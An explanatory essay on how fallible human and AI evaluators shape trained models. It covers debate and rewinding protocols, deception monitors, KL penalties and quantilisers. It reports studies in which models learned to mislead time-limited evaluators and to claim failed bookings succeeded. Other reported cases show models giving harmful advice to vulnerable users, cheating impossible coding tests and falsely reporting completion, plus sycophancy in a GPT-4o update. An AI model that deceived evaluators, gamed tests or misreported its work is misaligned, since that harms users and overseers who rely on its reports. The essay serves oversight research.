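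Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them with an *obfuscated argument*. The dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest opponent has to name the false step, it will guess correctly one time in a thousand and lose the rest. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. One earlier protocol avoids them by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but this gives up the speed of narrowing the dispute.

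### Probabilities instead of accusations

In the *prover-estimator* protocol, first published in 2025, the honest critic does not have to find the mistake. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

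In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9 per cent. Together these probabilities imply one expected mistake, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To rescue it, the prover has to show that some probability is wrong. If it picks a step and says "too low", it is right by 0.001 when the step is true and wrong by 0.999 when it is false. Its average gain is

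0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The prover cannot benefit from a mistake that nobody can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

Some correct arguments lose too. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps and all are true, a dishonest estimator can make it seem likely to fail while giving each step a probability of 99.9 per cent. The prover gains only 0.001 by disputing any one of them. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion. An argument that needs only 900 of its 1,000 steps is more stable. To make it as likely to fail as to succeed, the estimator would have to lower the average probability to about 95 per cent, and the prover could then gain about 0.05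 by disputing a typical step.

For software, a stable argument might be a large set of tests, none decisive alone. The honest prover needs only one stable argument made of claims it can resolve, but it may be unable to find one for some true conclusions. A lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong.

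An earlier version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three of the authors corrected this by using the overall probability of each claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol with a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

All these proofs take the judge's answers to the small questions as given. Debate moves evaluator error from the original question to the small ones and reduces it if people answer the small ones more accurately. The museum's staff may believe the legend about the town hall but still read the date correctly when a debater shows them the archive page. If they also believe the archive is unreliable, the debate ends with the wrong date.

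Even a correct verdict covers only the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still disclose undesirable information in the transcript.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

A protocol can tolerate some wrong answers from the judge if there are few enough of them. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which. The critic may choose any set of questions with a total probability of at most ε and replace the judge's answer with any other whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such replacement.

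A low average error rate can give protection here, because a conclusion must hold up wherever the errors fall. It gave none when training searched for the one output that the evaluator overrated. The requirement is strict. If 0.1 per cent of the questions in μ concern the town hall and ε is 1 per cent, the critic can replace every answer about the town hall, and no argument that depends on those answers can succeed.

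The choice of distribution μ also matters. A judge may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters can steer towards strange ones, so every question in a debate could come from that 1 per cent. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about most of them.

The assumption is hard to check. Measuring ε requires correct answers to compare with the judge's, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. Developers could pay a team of experts to spend longer on a sample, which would reveal the judge's mistakes except those the experts share. They could also set ε to roughly the highest value at which the system is still useful, but that wouldn't show that the protocol tolerates enough error. The protocol limits the damage from the judge's errors but doesn't correct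 them.

### Rewinding the system

Debate needs an honest debater, and developers may not have one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second debater with rewinding, which is possible with an AI system but not with a person. Developers restore the system to an earlier saved state, so that it remembers nothing that happened since.

Their method checks a long calculation that draws on many human judgements. Suppose an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. A person could in principle answer thousands of small questions about the records and combine the answers by a fixed procedure. The system claims to know the result of that procedure, and a checker with little time wants to confirm it.

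The system first works out a complete list of the answers a person would give. The checker then

1. confirms, with a standard kind of mathematical proof, that these answers lead to the claimed result;
2. asks a person a random sample of the questions and compares the answers with the list.

The sample is enough only if the calculation is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the answers leaves the result the same. The result can then be false only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are false. With ε = 5 per cent, 60 random checks will find at least one false answer with a probability of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

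Before asking for each entry, the checker restores the system to its state just after it worked out the list. Otherwise, the system could adjust its later replies to fit the earlier requests. Since the restored system has no record of the checker's other requests, it can do no better than if it had fixed the whole list in advance. This fails if the system can store information somewhere that the restoration doesn't reach.

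Guan and colleagues ran a test on calculations with up to 67 million questions, and the checker typically had to ask only about 76. For the largest calculation, checking took an eighth as long as doing the work directly, not counting a one-time preparation. A simple program that classifies handwritten digits stood in for the human judge.

The guarantee concerns what follows from the judge's answers. Robustness also protects the result from people's mistakes if they are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the questions in the calculation. But if they share a misconception that affects more of the answers, the checker can confirm a false result with great confidence. Rewinding prevents the AI system from misreporting a calculation, but it does not correct the evaluator's larger errors.

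### Whether help improves people's judgement

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether two simple kinds of such help improve people's judgment and found no overall benefit from either.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73 per cent right and those without got 74 per cent, a difference well within chance. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking would have scored 75 per cent.

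Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research had some value. But many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support, and one explained that "more often than not, AI is correct". Experts judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions for the wrong answers likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

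In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, an older model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who could talk to it scored 69 per cent, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent. The 73 per cent score was not significantly different from the model's own.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the experiment's factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, and each further exchange was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This suggests that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises scores but provides little oversight. If evaluators reward whatever the model says on subjects they don't know, training can't correct its errors on those subjects.

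These experiments did not test multi-round debates, and other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) reports that debate improved people's judgement of claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4 to 10 per cent compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. People with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2 per cent on COVID-19 claims, while sceptics who started out wrong gained 4.7 per cent.

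But the choice of comparison matters. In some earlier studies that favoured debate, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it was a poor strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a protocol beat a leading model that argued for the answer it thought correct.

Researchers have also used weaker AI systems to judge stronger ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate kept such a judge's performance stable during training on mathematics, although accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training on verified answers. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to spot where no answer is clearly correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed gap in ability. Success rates fell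 in all four games as the stronger system improved, so debate may help an evaluator less as training makes the system it judges more capable.

### A monitor that sees the whole record

The evaluator could also see the full record some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of these more laborious evaluations with many easier ones that use only part of the record. In the first CUDA example, a hidden failure scores −2 on the log alone and −5 on the full record. If training uses the average score and a fraction q of evaluations use the full record, a hidden failure scores −2 − 3q. A visible failure scores −4, so training favors honesty only if q is above two thirds.

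A penalty for getting caught reduces the number of inspections needed. If the penalty is an extra 17 points for each hidden failure discovered, honesty has the higher expected score once q is above 2/(3 + 17), or 10 per cent.

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a game. An agent does a task and receives the usual reward from an evaluator with a limited view. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the complete record and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A verifier then scores the monitor's report: +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. The monitor tries to maximise this score, V, while the agent tries to maximise its usual reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

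With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive, provided that an honest optimal policy exists and, for every deceptive policy π,

λ × (expected score of the best report on π) > e(π) − e(π*)

In the CUDA example, the right side of the condition is 1.5, the same difference in evaluator errors that limits the residual loss. If the monitor can prove a deception only when the installation fails, which is half the time, the expected score is c/2 and the condition becomes λc > 3. A smaller penalty would be enough, with λc just above 2, because hiding errors outscores honesty by only 1 in judged value.

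The verifier can make mistakes, as long as its average score for any report on any record is off by less than c/2. With c = 1 and errors of up to 0.4, a correct report scores at least −0.4 and an incorrect one at most −0.6, so the monitor still scores higher by being correct. With errors of 0.6, the order can reverse. The penalty must also be large enough to deter deception despite these errors. This limit on the verifier's error, like other limits on the largest error, is hard to establish, especially when the verifier reads free-form text. The game moves evaluator error to the verifier, whose task is easier because it has the full record and a specific accusation to check.

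Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3 per cent on a search task and 39.8 per cent on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

The theorem guarantees that the agent will be honest, but not that it will be the best one. In the CUDA example where the installation rarely succeeds, a suspicious evaluator prefers an honest attempt to stopping. Neither option involves deception, so the monitor reports nothing, and training still selects the attempt even though stopping is better.

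## Whether the ideal case describes real training

Perfect training on a fallible evaluator can produce a bad policy. To conclude that the systems developers actually train will be bad, we need four premises:

1. The policy with the highest judged value is much worse than the best policy.
2. Real training moves the system far enough towards that policy to matter.
3. The policies on the way there share its faults.
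4. Nobody discovers the faults and corrects them in time.

The formal results so far mostly concern the first premise, which holds for some evaluators but not others. Training can do harm without reaching the optimum. If the museum's assistant gives only a quarter of its answers in the polished way, it loses 1 of the 10 points of true value it could have had.

Weak training protects against a rare mistake by the evaluator, such as the one overrated output in 1,000, because the system may never try that output. It only reduces the harm from a common mistake.

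A system can also score close to the maximum and still behave well. If the evaluator had scored the museum's lively but true story at 11.9, training that gets within 1 per cent of the polished policy's 12 could produce either policy.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Developers also restrain training on purpose, usually with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That model largely imitates human writing, so a system that stays near it should rarely do anything bizarre. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

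KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all answers y

Q(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model, P(y) is its probability after training, and the divergence of P from Q is measured in nats. Training maximises average reward minus a multiple of this divergence.

Suppose training raises one kind of answer to half of all answers. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 6.2 nats if such answers started at one in a million, 2.8 nats if they started at one in a thousand, and 0.2 nats if they started at one in five. A strict penalty on this divergence can therefore keep overrated answers rare if they started rare, but it does much less to limit a habit the starting model already has, such as agreeing with the user.

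*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail even against very rare answers if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose an answer's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. A new policy raises the probability of an error above some threshold t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

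| Threshold t | Probability at the start | Probability afterwards | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | about 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | about 15 | 0.00003 |

The last policy gives its usual answers 999,999 times in a million, so its true value barely changes. It still gains 15 points of reward with almost no penalty. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

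The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, a training run that samples a million answers will almost certainly never sample it. Kwa and colleagues themselves think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, in which case true value could rise too.

They also proved, more reassuringly, that average true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of true value and that true value has no upper bound. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the fraction of each gain in reward that reflects a gain in true value equals the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. That fraction is half if both vary equally, and a tenth if the errors have three times the standard deviation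 of the true values.

This result holds only if the tails are thinner than its statement requires. For example, if true values and errors both follow exponential distributions, with averages of 0.5 and 1 respectively, the average error grows without limit as the penalty weight falls towards 1, but the average true value rises only to 1.

Independence matters even more. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on answers within 1 of the average have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Almost all the very highest scores then belong to overrated middling answers. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected answers never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, put the limit at 0, but it is higher because strict selection still favours the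 better middling answers. Either way, an evaluator whose errors average zero at every level of quality can still stop optimisation from finding excellent answers.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have raised average reward by about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. They therefore found no sign of the heavy-tailed failure in these small models. However, the test measured the reward models' scores, not the errors of the people whose judgements the models were trained on, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on true value.

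Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because an answer that appears once in a million can then add very little to the average. But the bound can introduce its own errors. For example, a share-trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Stopping training early serves the same purpose as a penalty, but developers must decide when to stop. They can use fresh human judgements to detect when a flawed reward model starts to lower quality. If the human evaluators are themselves flawed, however, their ratings keep rising while true value falls, so developers need some other source of information to choose the stopping point.

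### Choosing at random from the best outputs

Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems on catastrophic proxies that designers should limit how hard a system optimises. They recommend designs such as the *quantiliser*, which Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of outputs instead of always giving the highest-scoring one.

The table applies this to the evaluator who overrates the worst of 1,000 outputs. The true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, and the starting model produces each output equally often.

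| Fraction q | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (only the top-scoring output) | 0 |
| 1% | 8.96 |
| 10% | 9.41 |
| 50% | 7.49 |
| 100% (the starting model) | 5.00 |

Full optimisation loses everything, while choosing from the top tenth loses only 0.59. The loss is smaller because a quantiliser, which chooses from the top fraction q of the starting model's outputs, can make any output at most 1/q times as likely as it was. With q = 1 per cent, the probability of a disastrous output can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000, however much the evaluator overrates it.

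This limit does not help when the overrated behaviour is common. If the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the evaluator scores every agreeing answer above every correction, the top-scoring 10 per cent of answers will all agree with the user. The risk also accumulates in long tasks. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

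Choosing q is also difficult, because the best value in the table depends on how many outputs the evaluator overrates, and developers would have to estimate that number without relying on the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does, average true value eventually returns to that of the starting model as selection becomes stricter. In that case, a quantiliser with a very small q does no better or worse than the starting model.

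### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Experiments can show whether real training exploits people's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models that are small and old by 2026 standards, but they measured the models' effect on real people.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests. The tests stood in for human judgement because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

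Recruited evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer to a reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
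| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives the rises as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by 59 per cent in that reading setup and by 62 per cent in programming.

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness hardly changed. When an output is either right or wrong, evaluator error is the approval rate minus the rate of correct outputs, so it grew by roughly the same amount. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones tended to pass the evaluators' tests.

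Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiments. During training, the reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model that answered the questions saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to determine the answer.

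A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would therefore have been right only about 56 or 57 per cent of the time. In the original setup, accuracy started at about 52 per cent and ended at about 50. Hardly any improvement was possible, so most of the failure to improve didn't come from rewarding the wrong thing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model. They gave both models the whole story and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer setup but cut and withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, but something else in the new setup stopped accuracy from falling as reward rose.

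Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that the limits were realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either, and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. This is a fair defence of limiting the evaluator, but a weaker one of cutting the story for the system being trained, because the danger is that a system knows or could find the right answer and learns to give a more convincing answer instead.

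The critique does not refute the finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs after training. But the size of that increase reflects reward-model error and a system that lacked the information to do better, as well as evaluator error. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

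### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a separate reward model. They repeated rounds of conversation and retraining.

One task closely matches the hidden installation errors in the CUDA example. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it reported the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In other tasks, it learned to encourage drug use or to agree with extreme political views.

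The starting model had already undergone safety training and behaved well in most of the tasks, and the method found better-rated behaviour only by random sampling. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which is direct evidence against the hope that ordinary training is too weak to find an evaluator's faults. However, weak optimisation did limit the result for conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps.

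In a version of the therapy task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, and each user's background contained clues about their character. The assistant learned to give harmful advice to those users and appropriate advice to the rest. Training favours this because it raises average approval. Suppose vulnerable users approve of harmful advice 90 per cent of the time and good advice 30 per cent of the time, while everyone else approves of good advice 70 per cent of the time. Good advice for everyone gets an average approval of 69.2 per cent. Targeting raises it to 70.4 per cent, and nothing in the reward offsets this small gain.

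Adding standard safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it made the model look better on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another AI model flagged as harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the lies but taught the assistant to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring evaluator error alone. The system trained directly on the ratings and was tested on the same kinds of conversation it trained on. But the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, and they describe one of the four tasks as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows how a given fault in the evaluator affects the trained system, but not how common that fault is among real people. The shopping experiments in *RLHS* have the same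 strength and limit.

### Harm without a desire for approval

If Alex Turner is right that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal, a trained system won't necessarily search for ways to fool its evaluator, and it may never find the most extreme ways of earning a high score.

Williams and colleagues' models fit this description surprisingly well. When a trained model could write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being and only rarely gave openly harmful motives. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the answer, so it can't establish the model's goal, but the advice was harmful whatever the goal was. Turner's point gives reason to think a system is less likely to adopt an exotic plan to win approval, but approval could still reinforce bad habits.

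Those habits may be shallow. In his interview with Filan, Scott Emmons recalled a study in which researchers undid a model's safety training for about 12 cents. He expects the other effects of RLHF to be similarly shallow, even though the incentive to look good is a basic feature of the method. Developers can easily remove a shallow habit once they know about it, but they won't learn about it from the evaluator who reinforced it.

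### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows the same pressures in a commercial product. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and other features. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, cited too much focus on short-term feedback.

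Standard tests of OpenAI's update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

Evaluator error is a plausible explanation, since users approved of a model that served them worse. But OpenAI published no comparison with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the reward caused. The episode also bears on whether people discover faults in time, since the usual checks missed this one and it was exposed only after a few days of use by a much larger public.

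### Measuring evaluator error alone

A better experiment would remove the other sources of loss one by one. Researchers could use reading comprehension questions with known answers, let the AI system read every story in full, and limit the evaluators to three minutes per answer. They would draw training and test questions at random from the same pool to rule out a distribution shift.

For each question, the system would write a fixed list of 20 answers with arguments, and ten people would judge each answer. Their average judgement would be the score, so there would be no reward model to add errors. Picking the highest-scoring answer would be a perfect search of the list. Any shortfall from the best answer on the list would be residual loss, apart from noise in the averages.

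Suppose the lists contain a correct answer to 90 per cent of the questions, but the highest-scoring answer is correct for only 75 per cent. The residual loss is 15 percentage points. If a system trained in the usual way to choose from the same lists gets 78 per cent right, imperfect training has recovered 3 of those points:

90 − 78 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 78) = 15 − 3

Researchers could then lengthen the lists from 20 answers to 200. If the loss grew, that would mean a wider search finds more of the evaluators' mistakes, whereas a smaller loss would mean the longer lists mainly add better answers that people can recognise.

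The main obstacle is the human time required. With 100 questions, the first version needs 20,000 judgements, or 1,000 hours of work, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. An AI judge with a restricted view could do the work with little human time, but the results would reflect that judge's mistakes rather than people's.

### AI agents that do alignment research

The stakes are higher if the work that people misjudge is AI safety research. Some researchers hope to have AI agents do more and more of the work of aligning their more capable successors. At each stage, people and agents would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent does not covertly pursue its own goal.

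Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such an assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent sabotages the research. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones they miss.

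Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors before training, and reviewers can recognise 80 of them. If training removes nine tenths of the recognisable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of those. The share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20 to 71 per cent, even though the reports have improved and the number of hidden errors hasn't changed. The danger is that reviewers will find fewer faults and trust the reports more than they should.

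The reports do get worse if training replaces visible errors with hidden ones, as it did when filtering taught the booking assistant to discourage bookings instead of lying. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons reviewers might miss more errors. Agents make mistakes that people would not expect, they produce more work than people can check carefully, and their arguments may become too hard to follow.

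Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers all support the conclusion that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten are wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent.

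Bowkis and colleagues support this with argument and examples rather than an experiment on research agents. They report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These results show that models of early 2026 could present failure as success, but not that the mistakes are concentrated where people cannot see them, since the testers caught these.

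### Work where ordinary feedback may be enough

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human feedback is reliable for some tasks that lack exact criteria, including much writing. A reader can usually tell whether a letter is clear and polite, even if nobody can define either quality. They also accept that, in most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and new theory corrected the mistake.

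This supports an optimistic view of everyday systems. The evaluator doesn't have to be right the first time if each mistake does little harm, people discover it later, and developers retrain on what they find. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is an example. Safety assessments lack this protection, because people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after the dangerous system is in use.

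The optimistic view still depends on somebody discovering the mistake, which low stakes do not guarantee. If a booking tool fails and the assistant invents a booking, the traveller will find out at the airport and can complain. But if the assistant instead talks the traveller out of the trip, they may never learn that the tool failed.
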